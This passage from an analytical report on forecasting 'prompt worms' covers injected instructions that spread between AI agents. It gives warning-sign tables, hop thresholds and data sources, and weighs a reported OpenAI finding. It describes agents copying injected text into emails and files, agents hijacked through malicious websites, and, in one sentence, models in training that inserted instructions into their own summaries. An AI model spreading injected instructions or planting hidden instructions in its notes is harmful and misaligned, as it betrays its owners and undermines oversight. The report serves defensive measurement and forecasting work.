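| Unsupervised messages between agents | Early | Nobody regularly | Over 100,000 in a week on Moltbook | A large consumer product connects different owners' agents by default | One company's test agents, or one owner with thousands |
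| Spread between owners without stolen credentials | Late | Security companies, agent makers | No confirmed case | One confirmed case | Many agents reading the same poisoned page |
| Number of hops in the wild | Late | Nobody regularly | No confirmed chain | Three or more | Copies that the attacker sent directly |
| Near-identical messages from many agents | Late | Nobody, though model providers and email services could | Unpublished | The number doubles within a day | Marketing, or an update that changes agents' wording |
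| Time from first report to takedown | Late | Security companies, after an outbreak | Under 2 hours to 3 days in August 2026 | Longer than the infection's doubling time | Quick removal of one popular source while others stay online |

Three hops are a more useful threshold than one because an agent can pass the text on once just by quoting an email in its reply. A chain of three would show that copies of copies still work, the stage at which the direct-message attacks in *AgentWorm* tended to fail. A chain of more than five would be longer than that experiment could measure.

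The number of hops still has to be weighed against the number of failures. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one text spread a single hop only about 5% of the time. At that rate, an infected agent would have to reach more than 20 others to infect one on average. With enough attempts, an attacker could get such a text to spread three hops, but it would be unlikely to cause a mass outbreak.

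Confirmed spread between agents with different owners is the strongest sign in the table, but it might come too late to help much. If infected agents had five contacts an hour, defenders would have only a few hours to deploy a filter, and public confirmation could easily take longer than that. At five contacts a day, a public report could still help. The best warning would be a small worm that died out by itself. The faulty first version of Code Red could have been such a warning.

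### What agencies and databases collect

No one regularly publishes data on several of the most informative signs, though some would be fairly easy to measure. OpenClaw's developers already receive usage data from active agents and could ask owners to share whether the sandbox is on. Model providers could count how often an agent's outgoing message repeats instructions from an incoming one, although ordinary quoted replies would add many false matches.

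Public agencies mostly publish test results and alerts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public hijacking competition. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper, as did Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CISA and its counterpart in Singapore have issued alerts about package worms. Neither kind of publication would give a running total of hijacked agents.

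The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), describes a flaw named ClawJacked. Attackers had exploited it "in the wild", according to a summary labelled "AI generated". Another entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), also has an AI-generated summary, which states that over 1,800 exposed agents leaked sensitive data. The database is convenient for finding cases, but readers should check the original report to see whether attackers really used a flaw, because that makes a large difference to a forecast.

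AI developers know more, and they choose what to publish. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour over six months, under a new reporting framework. One describes models in training that subverted their own work by adding instructions to the summaries they write when they run out of space. This is another possible source of false alarms, because hostile-looking text in an agent's notes may not have come from an attacker.

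Anthropic has published more systematic figures, but they cover criminals who use its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Only 54 of the accounts had used Claude to move through a victim's network. A hijacked agent runs on an innocent owner's account, so these figures could stay flat throughout a prompt worm outbreak.

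Guru and colleagues also found that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has no entries for the steps an AI takes without human direction, so analysts who use it to sort incidents will find it hard to count those steps. The stages that Brodt and colleagues proposed could help if databases also recorded whether the text copied itself and whether it reached another owner.

The law may not fill the gap. According to GovAI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. A prompt worm that infected a few hundred agents and then faded would give forecasters useful evidence, but it would be far from a catastrophe.

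### Does this "AI worm" change the forecast?

A reader of Cross's article on OpenAI's discovery, with its picture captioned "AI Worms", can ask five questions to help decide how much it matters.

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's discovery |
|---|---|
| Did written instructions do the spreading, without malicious code or stolen credentials? | Yes. Agents copied the text into emails, files and code comments. |
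| Did it reach real agents with different owners? | No. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. |
| How many hops did it make? | The published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain. |
| Would the same text work on many agents in use today? | Unknown. The email and file cases used internal versions of a small model, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5. |
| Would this news be likely even if no outbreak were coming? | Yes. OpenAI built its automated attacker to find weaknesses of many kinds, and it would turn some up either way. |

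The answer to the last question limits how far the forecast should move. Suppose the reader had put the chance of a mass outbreak in the next year at 5%, and thinks the article is 1.2 times as likely to appear if an outbreak is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises the chance to about 6%. A confirmed three-hop chain between strangers' agents might be ten times as likely if an outbreak is coming, which would raise the same 5% to about 34%. These ratios are guesses, but they show why a small real outbreak should move the forecast much more than a laboratory finding.

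A reader can rule out some stories as signs of this threat by asking one or two questions. The worm in Mogensen's article for *Scientific American* attacked ordinary computers on an isolated network, so it is evidence about AI-driven worms, not about hijacked agents.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a malicious agent "recruiting other agents" to mine cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes more plainly what appears to be the same tool, the agent mentioned earlier that takes over exposed AI models. It uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Because this is a real criminal operation, it should somewhat raise a forecast for AI-driven malware, but hardly affect one for prompt worms.
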